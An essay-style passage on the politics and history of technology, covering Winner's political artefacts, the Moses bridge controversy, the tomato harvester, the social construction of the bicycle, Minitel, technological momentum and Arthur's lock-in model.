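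Both stories involve a powerful man with a plan, and Winner admitted that they sound almost like conspiracies. But he thought technology could be political without a plan. During the 1970s disabled Americans pointed out how many buses, buildings and pavements they could not use. Most of the designers had never thought about disabled people, but their designs still shut them out of public life. Winner concluded that justice required a remedy even though hardly anyone had meant any harm.

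Winner's most useful example is the mechanical tomato harvester, which researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. It cuts the plants and shakes the fruit loose in a single pass, whereas pickers used to go through a field three or four times. Later models also sort the tomatoes electronically. Because the machine handles the fruit roughly, researchers bred new varieties that were hardier and less tasty. Machine harvesting cost about $5 to $7 a ton less than harvesting by hand, but each harvester cost more than $50,000. That price comes to $50 a ton when spread over 1,000 tons of tomatoes, and $2.50 a ton over 20,000 tons, so the machine suited large growers far better than small ones.

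The number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, while the total crop rose substantially. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs. Some of this might have happened anyway, because the US government closed the Bracero programme at the end of 1964. Growers had used the programme to hire Mexican labourers on short contracts, and those who expected a shortage of pickers had a reason to mechanise. A smaller and cheaper machine would probably have let more of the 4,000 mechanise.

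California Rural Legal Assistance, an organisation representing farmworkers and others, sued the university for spending public money on research that helped a handful of private interests. The university replied that this reasoning would end all research with any possible practical use. William Friedland and Amy Barton, who studied the controversy, concluded that the harvester's developers had not wanted to concentrate the industry. Winner accepted this and thought it made the case more instructive. For decades American agricultural colleges had tended to favour large agribusiness firms, so one well-meant invention after another helped the same people.

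In Winner's view, societies therefore face two kinds of choice. They can accept or reject a technology altogether, as in disputes over a dam, and if they accept it, they can still argue over its details, such as the route of a power line. A company that develops an AI model faces both choices too. The details can matter a great deal. When engineers added electronic sorters to the harvester, they changed its effect on the balance of wealth and power in Californian farming. Winner compared such decisions to laws because they set a framework that may last for generations, and he thought people should examine them as carefully. Like Collingridge in the same year, he thought people have most freedom when they first introduce a technology.

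### Technologies that require a kind of authority

Moses could have raised his bridges, and the university could have worked on a smaller harvester. Winner's other claim concerns technologies that allow no such choice. He found a forceful version of it in Friedrich Engels's 1872 essay *On Authority*, which attacked the anarchists' hope of abolishing authority. Engels asked them to imagine that the revolution had happened and the workers owned the cotton mill. Work in each room would still have to keep pace with the other rooms and with the steam engine. Each worker would have to keep regular hours and follow instructions, or production would stop. Engels thought the same of railways and of ships at sea, and he called the machinery of a big factory "much more despotic" than small capitalists had ever been.

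Winner points out that Marx seems to disagree. In *Capital*, Marx expected modern industry to end the division of labour that tied each worker to a single operation for life, and he blamed capitalism for preserving it.

Engels proved less than he seems to have thought. Later in the same essay he allows that the workers might settle a dispute by majority vote, and he still calls the result authority, because the outvoted have to comply. The mill therefore requires everyone to keep a common timetable, but it does not require an owner or a manager to set that timetable, which is what most people would mean by despotism.

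Winner separates technologies that *require* certain social conditions from technologies that are *compatible with* them. Engels thought a mill requires discipline in the same practical sense that a car requires wheels. A technology is strongly compatible with a social arrangement if the two go well together but people could run the technology in other ways. Winner also separates conditions inside the technical system, such as the chain of command on a ship, from conditions in the society around it. Together, the two distinctions give four different claims, and people who argue about technology often shift between them.

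| | Inside the technical system | In the surrounding society |
|---|---|---|
| **Requires** | An atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command | Safe reliance on nuclear power requires an authoritarian state |
| **Is compatible with** | Large railways and refineries suit central management | Solar power suits local democracy |

Winner fully accepted the claim about the bomb. He thought a weapon that can destroy a city needs a rigid hierarchy to control it under any regime, and that democracies should try to keep the habits of that hierarchy from spreading. The claim about railways comes from the historian Alfred Chandler, who argued in *The Visible Hand* (1977) that American railways could not have moved goods safely and regularly over long distances without salaried managers, each supervising part of the line, and that traditional family firms could not handle the work. Winner agreed that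 the evidence shows a strong fit between large technical systems and central management, but he left open whether such systems require it. He mentioned Swedish car assembly teams and Yugoslav plants under workers' management as possible counterexamples.

People who dislike a railway's hierarchy can keep the trains and change the management, unless the railway requires the hierarchy, in which case they can only do without the railway. Winner noticed that those in charge tend to speak as if the hierarchy were required. When someone proposes that the staff share in decisions, for example, a manager might reply that this is no way to run a railway. This reply often ends the discussion, although the manager is assuming that smooth running outweighs anything else the staff might care about.

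Nuclear power is the hardest of Winner's cases. The environmentalist Denis Hayes had written that safe reliance on it might be possible only in a totalitarian state. In 1975 the legal scholar Russell Ayres argued more carefully about plutonium, which reactors produce and which some engineers wanted to recycle as fuel. Because thieves could make a bomb from it, Ayres expected governments to vet and watch the industry's workers, tap telephones and perhaps, after a theft, search the whole country for the missing plutonium. Winner conceded that none of these measures was strictly necessary. But he thought that each would seem compelling once the plants were running, and that engineers who hoped to design the problem away were "dead wrong".

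France has tested part of this by separating plutonium from spent fuel for decades and using it in its reactors. Governments there still lose elections, so Hayes's claim about the surrounding state looks false. The security checks, armed escorts and official secrecy around French plutonium closely match what Ayres predicted, but they have stayed mostly within the industry. Winner might answer that nobody has yet stolen any of the plutonium, and that the real test would come after a theft.

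Winner also warned against assuming that a technology's requirements are the same in all circumstances. A ship at sea may need one captain and an obedient crew, but a ship out of service at the dock needs only a caretaker.

### How low were the bridges?

The bridges became the most famous of these examples. In *Do Politics have Artefacts?*, the German sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999) found 151 citations of Winner's essay in journals alone. Many who retold the story had altered it. In one German version, Moses was an architect, his parkways were the only way to the beaches, and Winner had grown suspicious and uncovered the plot.

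Joerges checked Caro's book and found that the story about Moses's intention rested on conversations with two people. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer and close associate of Moses, said that Moses had told him to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, had noticed the low bridges decades later and measured one at eleven feet at the kerb. Koppelman inferred the purpose from the height, so Shapiro was Caro's only witness to what Moses intended.

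Joerges also offered an innocent explanation for the low bridges. American parkways routinely excluded buses and lorries, and he knew of only one exception, the road from Washington to Mount Vernon. Engineers saw no reason to pay for high bridges over a road that no high vehicle could legally use. People could also reach the coast by railway or by Long Island's dense network of ordinary roads. Joerges thought that Black families had many other reasons to avoid Jones Beach. He reported that few poor Black people seemed to go there even after many more of them had cars, though he admitted that this was an impression passed on by correspondents. He still called Moses a "structural racist" and an "undemocratic scoundrel".

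The ban on buses is a weaker objection than it looks, because a legislature can lift a ban much faster than it can raise 200 bridges. According to Caro, Moses wanted the bridges low in case a later government let the buses in. If so, the bridges' political purpose was to back up the ban, and they would have had their main effect only after its repeal.

Woolgar and Cooper (1999) replied to Joerges in the same issue of *Social Studies of Science*, in *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*. They printed a bus timetable, and had discussed with the editor whether to publish it alone as the shortest refutation in history. But they refused to conclude that Joerges was right. They regarded the bridge story as an urban legend that people would keep telling in new versions, and they thought nobody could establish what Moses had intended.

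In *Scams Cannot be Busted*, Joerges (1999) replied that he had never set out to prove the story false. He wanted scholars to handle such parables carefully in teaching, and he doubted Winner's general claim for every artefact, whatever the truth about these bridges. He added that he had deliberately picked historians who took a kinder view of Moses. This admission means that his account cannot serve as the neutral record that later writers took it for. Woolgar and Cooper were too quick to give up on the facts, since the bridges can be measured even if Moses's state of mind cannot be recovered.

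In 2017 Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University who had long doubted the story, recorded the clearances of 20 bridges, viaducts and overpasses on other parkways of the period. These included the Saw Mill and Hutchinson parkways in Westchester County, north of New York City, where designers had set most of the standards for American parkways. He compared them with the 20 original structures on Moses's Southern State Parkway. The clearances on Moses's road were substantially lower, and Campanella concluded that Shapiro had been right.

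Joerges had written that Moses did nothing different from any other parks commissioner, but that now looks wrong about the height of bridges. If the ban on buses applied to parkways generally, it can't explain why his bridges were lower than the rest, but their setting or their cost might. Joerges stressed that Moses fitted each bridge individually into its landscape. *Robert Moses Bridge Story Debunked*, an Outside the Beltway blog post that quotes at length from a *Washington Post* fact-check, includes a statement by the Columbia historian Kenneth Jackson that the landscape architect in charge of designing the bridges attributed their height to cost.

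The same post gives figures that help show whether the difference had any effect. Of the parkways whose average clearances Campanella cited, the Saw Mill had the highest, at 123.2 inches. The historian Peter Shulman points out that a modern bus is about 118 inches high and that a driver needs a safety margin, so buses could hardly have used the Saw Mill either. Winner's own figure for the height of a bus, twelve feet, weakens the story further, because a bus that high (144 inches) would also have hit a bridge of 123.2 inches. The one bridge that Koppelman measured, at 132 inches, would have stopped Winner's bus but not Shulman's. Whether a bus can use a route depends on the lowest bridge, and averages don't show its height.

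It seems more likely than not that Moses wanted the bridges low at least partly to keep buses out. Shapiro told Caro so in interviews, and the bridges' measurements fit his account. Shapiro insisted that Caro use nothing from the interviews until after he died, which gave him less reason to protect Moses but also meant that no later historian could question him. It is much less likely that the bridges themselves kept many people from Jones Beach, because the law already barred buses from the parkways and other roads led to the coast.

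### What remains without the bridges

Mark Coeckelbergh, in *The Public Thing*, accepts that the bridge story is untrue but says that it still illustrates how artefacts can have political consequences, intended or not. An untrue story cannot be evidence for that claim, but there is plenty of other evidence. Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News* (2021) notes that, whatever the truth about these overpasses, it is well established that planners have designed roads and highways with racist intentions. In the preface to the second edition of *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner similarly says that whatever people think of the bridges, they can look for political artefacts in other places.

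Joerges thinks that the power people find in buildings and machines belongs to those with the authority to decide who may use them, and that the shape of a building or machine constrains people only rarely and in trivial ways. Steps at the entrance to a courthouse are a counterexample. They keep a wheelchair user out even if no rule excludes her and the judge is eager to let her in, and for her this isn't trivial. Joerges could reply that someone had the authority to build a ramp and didn't. That explains why the steps are still there, but a ramp would help her only because of its shape.

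If the bridge example fails, Winner loses his most vivid case of a designer who meant to exclude people and succeeded through the design alone. His examples of the steps, the harvester and the bomb do not depend on it. Most of them don't depend on anyone's bad intentions either, so they are harder to dismiss with a more sympathetic account of the designer's motives.

### Intended, embodied and realised value

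Joseph Pitt's defence of neutrality would hold even if Caro's story were entirely true. The blueprint in his argument is of an overpass, and he had Moses in mind. Pitt defines a value as a preferred state of affairs that some person or group endorses and acts on. By that definition Moses had values, and his engineers translated them into the bridge's dimensions, but someone who measures the bridge will find only the dimensions. Pitt's question about whose values an object contains is also fair here. Shapiro carried out the order, a landscape architect drew the stonework and officials approved the money, and they need not have agreed about who belonged on the beach.

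This argument depends mainly on its definition of values. If only people can endorse things, then no bridge has values. But Winner claimed that a bridge's shape could favour some people over others for as long as it stood, not that the bridge endorsed anything. Pitt can accept that and still say that the values are Moses's. So far they disagree mainly about wording, but they also disagree about what to do next. Moses died in 1981, so nobody can hold him to account or change his mind, and an official who wants buses on the Southern State Parkway will have to deal with the bridges.

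Miller's test gives a more definite answer than Pitt's blueprint, though the answer depends on the history. In his account, a low bridge embodies a value only if there is no other good reason for its height, such as cost or the look of the landscape. The bridge therefore passes the test if Shapiro was right and fails if the landscape architect was, and nobody can tell which of them was right by examining the bridge.

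Ibo van de Poel and Peter Kroes, who had offered the sea dike as an artefact that is not neutral, divide the question differently. They distinguish:

- **intended value**, which is what the designers hoped to bring about;
- **embodied value**, which an artefact has if people designed it for that value and its properties really are capable of bringing it about in suitable use;
- **realised value**, which is what comes about when people use it.

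A value can be intended without being embodied, or embodied without being realised. If engineers miscalculate when designing a dike, they intend safety but the dike does not embody it. A sound dike embodies safety until the local authority lets it decay, after which the people behind it may drown. A value can also be realised without being embodied, as when a surgeon saves a life with an ordinary kitchen knife. An investigator who wants to know whether an artefact embodies a value therefore has to ask what its designers were trying to do and whether its physical properties could do it.

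If Shapiro told the truth, Moses intended exclusion. His bridges embodied it if they were low enough to stop the buses of the day, but the bus heights needed to check this are missing. The bridges realised little of that exclusion while the ban was in force.

The harvester is a better test because the facts are clearer. Its developers wanted to pick tomatoes cheaply with less labour. The machine could do that, and it did, saving $5 to $7 a ton. Cheap harvesting was therefore an intended, embodied and realised value. The industry also became more concentrated, as the number of growers fell by some 3,400 in about a decade. But if Friedland and Barton are right, no designer intended that concentration, so the harvester does not embody it by van de Poel and Kroes's standard. By the same standard, Winner was wrong to call the machine "in a true sense an embodiment" of an unequal social order.

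By this test, the loss of jobs was much closer to the designers' purpose than the loss of small farms, although Winner treats the two together. A machine saves labour by replacing people whom a farmer would otherwise pay, so much of the saving per ton was wages no longer paid for the 32,000 lost jobs. The developers could not have wanted the machine to work without wanting it to do the pickers' work, though they may have regretted what happened to the pickers, and some may have thought that there would soon be no pickers to hire.

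A defender of Winner could object that a test based on intention misses the harms he cared about most. Nobody designed the courthouse steps to exclude people, nor most of the buses and pavements that disabled people could not use. Van de Poel and Kroes can answer that their test was meant to separate what people built an artefact for from what else it does, not to list everything bad about it. Someone who wants to redesign the artefact needs to know both its purpose and its other effects. The harvester tended to favour large farms, because its price and size gave them an advantage wherever growers used it. One can say that, and sue the university over it, without claiming that anyone designed the machine to create inequality.

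The distinction becomes harder to apply as a technology gets older. The harvester's first developers could say that they had not foreseen what would happen to small growers. But harvesters had been in use in California for years when engineers added electronic sorters, which replaced workers who had been sorting tomatoes by hand. An engineer who knows who will lose from a design, and chooses it over one that would spare them, may not intend the loss but has at least decided that it is acceptable, and that decision is political in Winner's sense.

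## Technology as the product of social groups, 1984 to the 2000s

Moses and McCormick could each impose the design they wanted. With most technologies nobody has that power, and several designs compete for years before one becomes standard. In *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984), the sociologists Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker offered a method for explaining which design wins. They borrowed a rule from the study of scientific disputes, where some of their colleagues explained true and false beliefs in the same way, without treating a belief's truth as the reason people accepted it. Applied to technology, the rule means that an artefact's success has to be explained and can't also serve as the explanation.

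They used this to challenge the common assumption that the best design wins on its merits. Histories of plastics, for example, often begin with the excellent properties of Bakelite, as though these made its success inevitable. But for about ten years after its inventor published the process in 1909, hardly anyone saw it as the marvellous material it later proved to be. In 1918 the sale of surplus wartime phenol, one of its ingredients, made Bakelite cheap enough to compete with celluloid, though its properties had not changed.

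### The bicycle and the air tyre

Pinch and Bijker developed their method on the bicycle. In the 1870s and 1880s the standard machine was the high-wheeled Ordinary, later nicknamed the penny-farthing. Nobody in the 1880s could have predicted the path from there to the modern low-wheeled "safety" bicycle, though textbook histories draw it as a straight line and treat the other designs as curiosities. Lawson's Bicyclette, which had a low front wheel and a chain driving the back one, looks like the ancestor of the modern machine, but it failed commercially. Some of the safer high-wheelers that historians now pass over went into commercial production.

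To explain what happened, they first identify the *relevant social groups*, whose members share an understanding of what the artefact is and what it is for. The Ordinary's riders were "young men of means and nerve", who used it mainly for sport. Women were a separate group, because convention allowed them tricycles but not bicycles. In 1885 a magazine's advice column told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Another group was the anti-cyclists, who threw stones at riders and pushed sticks into their wheels.

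Under this method, a feature is a problem only if some social group sees it as one. Young men who rode the Ordinary to show off their nerve had little reason to mind its height, but it caused several problems for women in long skirts. The solution doesn't have to be technical. A manufacturer could make the wheel smaller, or the public could stop objecting to women in trousers.

Pinch and Bijker use the term *interpretative flexibility* for the way one object can mean different things to different groups, and for the corresponding freedom in how people design it. Their best example is the air tyre, which John Boyd Dunlop introduced to cycling in 1888, according to Cycle Publishing. The groups saw it in these ways:

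- Dunlop and his supporters offered it as a cure for vibration, which was severe on small wheels.
- Sporting cyclists on high wheels did not think vibration was a problem, so they saw no use for a cure.
- Most engineers thought it a monstrosity. One reviewer expected it to lose air and to slip on muddy roads, and thought its ugliness alone would keep it out of general use.
- The general public found it funny, and messenger boys guffawed at the "sausage tyre".

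Dunlop's supporters also faced competition from springs, which most makers of low-wheeled bicycles offered in some kind to absorb the shaking. Then somebody fitted air tyres to a racing bicycle. The crowd laughed when it came onto the track, until it outpaced every rival. Race organisers soon had to give high-wheelers a considerable head start against low-wheelers with air tyres, and before long no serious racer would compete on anything else.

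Pinch and Bijker call this kind of outcome *closure*, which happens when the relevant groups come to regard a problem as solved, even if it isn't solved in an engineer's sense. The makers of the Facile, a high-wheeler somewhat lower than most, tried to close the argument about safety by advertising "almost absolute safety", although engineers knew that the rider still sat dangerously high and far forward. The air tyre reached closure differently. Nobody persuaded sporting cyclists that they needed protection from vibration, but they accepted the tyre as the solution to a different problem, how to go as fast as possible. By 1898 people took it for granted that a safety bicycle had low wheels, a rear chain drive, a diamond-shaped frame and air tyres. Pinch and Bijker therefore date its invention to the period from 1879 to 1898 rather than to a single event in 1884.

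Someone who believes that designs succeed on merit can answer that the laughter stopped because the tyre was fast, and that no advertisement could have made a slow tyre win races. Pinch and Bijker anticipated a similar argument, pointing out that speed need not be what matters most in a bicycle and that a race track is a poor guide to an ordinary road. Both sides are right. The case refutes the idea that a design can be best regardless of what anyone wants from it, but it doesn't show that any design could have won with the right supporters. Pinch and Bijker also decline to explain how the engineers came to accept the tyre, calling it "another story". This omission matters because the engineers had objected on technical grounds, and better tyres may have persuaded them.

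### Winner's empty box

A "black box" is a device that people use without looking inside. Followers of this approach, who became known as constructivists, proposed to open the box and find the disputes that had produced the device. In *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, Winner (1993) wrote that he thought they had left out most of what mattered politically.

He asked who decides which groups are relevant. A historian who follows the people arguing over a design will miss anyone they never consulted, along with any option that nobody was in a position to propose. In the case of the tomato harvester, this historian would meet engineers, plant breeders and growers, but probably not the pickers. The pickers no doubt had a clear view of the harvester, but recording it would not be enough. Russell, an early critic quoted on the website STS Infrastructures, wrote that an explanation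 must cover what groups think of an artefact and also "what they are able to do about it". Klein and Kleinman, in *The Social Construction of Technology*, likewise complain that the approach treats society as a set of groups and largely hides the differences in their power.

Winner also objected that constructivists explained where technologies come from but paid almost no attention to how those technologies affect people afterwards. A constructivist study could follow the harvester's development up to the first successful harvest and stop before the small growers went out of business. He also thought the constructivists had no standard for judging a technology. If one group sees the courthouse steps as dignified and another sees them as a barrier, the constructivist records both views without judging between them.

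Constructivists can partly answer the complaint about missing groups by citing the 1984 paper. It counts a group as relevant if the artefact means anything to its members, even if they have no say, and it included women in the bicycle's history although convention then kept them from riding. Bijker had also shown an interest in people whom planners ignore. *Do not despair* (Bijker, 1990) discusses the Cypress Structure, an elevated motorway in Oakland, California, that collapsed in the 1989 earthquake. On live television, a man who lived beside the motorway told a panel of experts that he had been the first to help people in their cars, yet "nobody came to me and asked how it was". But he was noticed only because of the disaster, and a study of how engineers had agreed on the motorway's design could easily have left him out.

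Their answer about consequences is weaker. Pinch and Bijker had left the link between artefacts and wider politics to a later stage of research, which was reasonable in a paper proposing a new method. But that stage was meant to show how a group's political situation affects what it wants from an artefact, so even if somebody completed it, the artefact's effects would still need a separate study.

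As for standards, Aibar, in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, denied that there was any conspiracy of silence among constructivists and pointed out that leading figures such as Bijker were turning to practical problems. A simpler defence is that treating winners and losers alike is a rule for explaining what happened, and a historian can follow it while privately thinking that the wrong side won. The rule even helps critics, who can't blame anyone for a design until someone has shown that another was possible. But it gives them no way to judge which design would have been better, so Winner was right that the standard has to come from somewhere else.

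### Feenberg's technical code

Philosophers disagreed about the approach. Brey's *Social Constructivism for Philosophers of Technology* cites Winner as a critic of it and Feenberg as someone trying to build it into the philosophy of technology. Feenberg had studied under Herbert Marcuse, as Alves notes in *La philosophie critique de la technique d'Andrew Feenberg*, and so came from a tradition of asking whose interests a supposedly rational system serves.

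In *From Information to Communication*, Feenberg accepts the constructivists' account of how one idea of an artefact's purpose prevails over its rivals. He adds that engineers then turn the winning idea into a specification, or *technical code*, which expresses a social choice in purely technical language. By the 1890s, for example, a proper bicycle had its seat well behind a small front wheel. Although this requirement covered only measurements, a factory that followed it was building for women, older riders and trips to the grocer's, and no longer for young men seeking thrills.

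This supports much of Winner's argument, because it explains how a political choice can go unnoticed. An engineer who joins the firm twenty years later can follow the code without knowing there was ever a dispute, and will sincerely describe the result as the way to build a bicycle. Feenberg's use of the idea is broader than van de Poel and Kroes's account of embodied value, since a code can favour the side that won the dispute in ways no designer intended.

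Unlike many critics of technology, Feenberg also thinks that users can change a design after experts have settled it. His main evidence comes from France.

### Minitel

In 1978 two senior civil servants, Simon Nora and Alain Minc, warned the French president that computers linked by telephone would change society as much as the industrial revolution had. They wanted the state to take the lead, partly to prepare the public and partly to create a protected market for French terminals. The telephone administration began a large trial in Brittany in spring 1981 and launched the system nationally the following year, according to *The Era of Fragmentation, Part 3* (2020). Its official name was Télétel, but people called it Minitel, after the terminal.

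The terminal was a small screen and keyboard with a built-in modem. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Minitel*, a user dialled a number on the telephone, waited for a tone, put the handset down and entered a short code to choose a service, such as 3615 SNCF for train tickets. The planners saw it as a way for households to look things up. The function keys had names like "Guide" and "Next Screen", and the keyboard was too clumsy for touch-typing. Each terminal connected to a central computer, not directly to other terminals.

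Users consulted the electronic telephone directory regularly but showed little interest in most of the other information. In 1982 hackers turned the technical support function of a service called Grétel into a way for users to write to each other live. Feenberg describes the operators' resistance as feeble and perhaps feigned, though in a later version, *From the Information Age to the Communication Age*, he says they were "furious at first". The operators made a fortune from the messaging. Other firms copied them, many offering erotic conversation under pseudonyms, and in the summer of 1985 the traffic overwhelmed the national data network and knocked banks and government agencies offline. By 1987 messaging took up 40% of the hours households spent on the system, although only a minority of users took part. People also found more serious uses for it, as in 1986, when students coordinated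 a national strike through the messaging service of the newspaper *Libération*.

The way people used Minitel changed what the engineers built next, whereas using a hammer as a paperweight leaves the hammer unchanged. Small firms wrote programs that could handle many conversations at once and split the screen between them. The telephone administration, which had planned a system for retrieving data, went on to create a messaging service for everyone with a terminal. An instrumentalist who described this as just people using a tool for their own purposes would leave out how their use changed the tool.

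They could do so only because of earlier decisions by other people. The administration gave away about five million terminals in ten years. Users of the comparable British system, Prestel, had to buy an expensive decoder, and it had only 76,000 subscribers after five years. The designers of the French terminal had considered labelling the function keys for the telephone directory ("City", "Street") but chose general names, so other services could use them too. Newspaper publishers, who feared for their advertising, had fought to stop the state from controlling what appeared on the screen. As a result, anyone with a publisher's licence could connect a computer to the French system, and from 1986 they did not even need the licence. Prestel at first allowed no outside computers. Feenberg also acknowledges that the French plans had not excluded messaging altogether. The case is good evidence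 that users can redirect a system whose designers left it open, but much weaker evidence that they can redirect a closed one.

### What closure leaves out

The constructivists' method works best on new technologies, as the bicycle and Minitel were when people argued over them. Researchers can use it to identify the rival designs, the groups behind them and the moment when another outcome was still possible. It is less informative about old technologies, because closure concerns what people think, and people may see a problem but be unable to do anything about it.

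Feenberg writes that low-density cities have locked in the car's function as transport. A resident of such a city can regard her car as a status symbol, an expense or a menace to children, but she still has to drive it to the shops. A constructivist could explain how the car came to mean transport, but explaining why she can't give it up would require looking at the distance to the shops, the bus timetable and the price of a house nearer the centre. Feenberg (2019) still recommends starting with the constructivists' equal treatment of winners and losers, but he thinks the Internet, which consists of layers built on one another, needs a layered explanation as well.

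Even when people succeed in reopening a settled design, most of it can stay in place. In the 1970s Californian riders adapted the bicycle for riding down mountains, a change that Rosen studied using Pinch and Bijker's method in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*. The riders gave the bicycle a new purpose, but most mountain bikes still have the basic features of the 1898 safety bicycle.

Wide adoption also doesn't make a technology permanent by itself. In 1991 Minitel had millions of terminals in French homes, thousands of services and the support of the state. Study Hall's *Sick of the Internet?* (2020) describes two wakes that its admirers held on the last two days of June 2012, when the service shut down. French households had been able to move to the web one at a time by buying a computer and a subscription, but a family in a suburb without buses has no similar replacement for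 its car that it can buy on its own.

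## How a technology gains a direction nobody chose

A family in a suburb without buses needs a car because builders put houses where land was cheap, shopkeepers followed the customers who drove, and a bus company dropped a route after its passengers had bought cars. None of them was trying to make the family drive. Several mechanisms can give a technology an unintended direction like this, and some are much harder to reverse than others.

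### Does technology develop in a fixed order?

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the American economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) used Marx's line about the hand-mill and the steam-mill to ask whether technology develops in a fixed order and whether each stage brings a particular kind of society with it.

Heilbroner answered yes to the first question, at least for societies that try to develop new methods of production. He thought the steam-mill had to follow the hand-mill, and nuclear power had to follow electricity, because technical progress has "one and only one grand avenue of advance". His first evidence was simultaneous invention. For example, in 1886 Charles Martin Hall in Ohio and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium with an electric current. Heilbroner inferred that inventors work along a shared frontier of knowledge. He added that progress is mostly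 gradual, since nobody tried to extract power from the atom in 1700, and that many scientists would be willing to predict in general terms what technology could do in 25 or 50 years.

He also gave reasons to expect an order. People can't build something until they understand it and have the skill to make its parts. James Watt and his partner Matthew Boulton, for example, had great trouble getting a piston to fit its cylinder. Other industries also have to adapt, which takes capital that a society accumulates slowly.

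The aluminium case does show that no single inventor was indispensable. If Hall had died young, aluminium would have become cheap at about the same time. But Hall and Héroult both had access to electric current and both knew that buyers wanted a cheaper metal, so they had the same commercial incentive as well as the same technical means. Prerequisites also set only the earliest point at which a technology can appear. No country could have built a nuclear power station before it understood electricity, but many have mastered electricity without ever building one.

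Heilbroner quotes a count by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan of 21 basically different means of flying and 20 or 30 methods of birth control. He uses it to show that inventions arrive in clusters and must therefore have a common cause. The count also suggests that many designs are possible once a goal comes within reach, which would make his avenue a wide one.

Societies that developed separately are a better test of whether technology follows a set path than two chemists who read the same journals. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but nobody there seems to have built carts, perhaps because they had no oxen or horses to pull them. In *No True Scotland*, the blogger criticalmaas collects other such surprising differences between premodern societies and argues that the possible paths are broader and more numerous than people assume. He also asks whether these cases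 are relevant to the modern era, when engineers everywhere can copy one another.

Heilbroner was more cautious about technology's effect on society. A steam-mill needs workers who arrive at fixed hours and supervisors who coordinate them, much as Engels had said. But the Soviet Union ran similar factories without capitalists, so Heilbroner thought Marx would have been nearer the truth if he had written that the steam-mill produces a society with industrial managers rather than industrial capitalists. He also repeated Gilfillan's warning about engineers who credited the typewriter with bringing women into offices. Japan had women office workers too, and they hardly used typewriters. Heilbroner settled for what William James had called "soft determinism". In his view, technology strongly influences how people organise production, but we can infer little about their politics from it.

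Heilbroner then asked why technology *seems* to run by itself. In a market economy, a firm adopts a machine because it is profitable, other firms have to respond, and no public body decides whether the change as a whole is welcome. To the people affected, the change feels like a force "as indifferent as it is imperious". He thought this was typical of a period in which societies had released technical change but had hardly begun to build institutions to guide it. If he was right, stronger public control should make technology seem less autonomous. But governments also find it hard to redirect systems they own or regulate closely, so the market can't fully explain why those systems seem autonomous.

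### Momentum in electric power

In *Networks of Power* (1983), the American historian Thomas Hughes compared how electricity supply grew in Chicago, Berlin and London between 1880 and 1930. He showed that engineers in all three had much the same knowledge but built very different systems. In Chicago, Samuel Insull bought up his rivals and supplied the city from a few very large power stations. In Berlin, one company provided most of the supply under an agreement with the city. London's many local authorities guarded their independence, and just before the First World War the city had 65 electricity suppliers using ten different frequencies.

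A believer in social shaping would expect this, but Hughes also noticed that the systems became harder to change as they grew, which he called "technological momentum". By the 1920s, manufacturers had factories full of tools for making one kind of equipment. Universities trained engineers to run the systems, banks had lent money against their future earnings, and regulators had written rules on the assumption that they would continue. Each of these groups had much more reason to extend the systems than to replace them.

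A dam at Muscle Shoals, Alabama, shows how a project's momentum can outlast its original purpose. The US government began it during the First World War to power factories making nitrates for explosives. The war ended before the dam was finished, so its supporters had to look for another use, which Winner would have called reverse adaptation. In 1933 the dam became part of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public body that sold electricity across the region.

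Hughes offered the idea of momentum to reconcile two groups of scholars. He thought constructivists were mostly right about young systems, which people can still shape, and determinists were closer to right about old ones, which do more to shape people. He did not think momentum was unstoppable. After the oil crisis of 1973, American car makers faced more expensive petrol, small imported cars, and new laws on pollution and fuel economy, and they began to make smaller and cleaner cars. But it took several pressures at once to bring about this change, and Americans kept driving.

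Nobody can measure a technology's "momentum" in advance, which limits the concept's value as an explanation. A historian can say that a system that survived had a lot of momentum, but that only restates the fact that it survived. A theory that predicted when a technology's lead would become too large for rivals to overcome would be more useful.

### How a small lead decides a market

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed that people who each choose sensibly can lock a whole market into one technology by accident (*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, 1989).

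Suppose two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, and each picks A or B and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. An adopter gets a payoff of 10 from the preferred technology and 8 from the other, plus 0.5 for every earlier adopter of whichever one he picks. The extra 0.5 is there because a popular machine has more mechanics, cheaper parts and better designs. Someone who prefers A therefore compares:

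- A, which pays 10 + 0.5 × (earlier adopters of A);
- B, which pays 8 + 0.5 × (earlier adopters of B).

Someone who prefers A will pick B only if B's extra adopters make up for the 2 points he loses by not choosing A. Each extra adopter is worth 0.5 points, so the two technologies are equally good for him when B leads by 4, and we can assume that he then sticks with A. If B leads by 5, he picks B, and so does everyone after him, because each new adopter adds to B's lead. The same applies to A, so the market locks in once either technology leads by 5.

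Until that happens, each adopter chooses the technology he prefers, and the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability. Neither technology has an advantage at the start, so each wins half the time.

Lock-in takes 25 adopters on average, although one market in 16 locks in after the first five. If the lead is *d*, the next adopter makes it *d* + 1 or *d* − 1 with equal probability. The average of (*d* + 1)² and (*d* − 1)² is *d*² + 1, so each adopter adds 1, on average, to the square of the lead. The square starts at 0 and must reach 25 for the market to lock in.

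Early adopters strongly influence which technology wins, though no adopter wants to decide anything for the others. When A leads by one, its chance of winning is 60%, and each further step adds ten percentage points. The first person to arrive, perhaps only because his old machine broke down that week, raises his technology's chances from 50% to 60%. An observer who knew every payoff could predict that one technology would take the whole market, but not which one.

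This result depends on a technology becoming more attractive as more people adopt it. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which presents an earlier version of the model, gives hydroelectric power as a case where the opposite happens. Engineers dam the best sites first, so each further dam costs more. When the leading technology becomes less attractive as it spreads, adopters drift back to its rival, the market ends up split, and it makes no lasting difference who arrived first.

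Reversing lock-in becomes more expensive with every adopter. When A leads by 5, someone who prefers B still chooses A, but only by a margin of 0.5, so a government could get them to choose B with a subsidy slightly above that. When A leads by 25, the margin is 10.5, more than the basic payoff from either technology. Arthur concluded that once the market has locked in, a small subsidy to the losing technology does nothing, while a large one may drive out the winner instead of restoring a balance.

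### When the weaker technology wins

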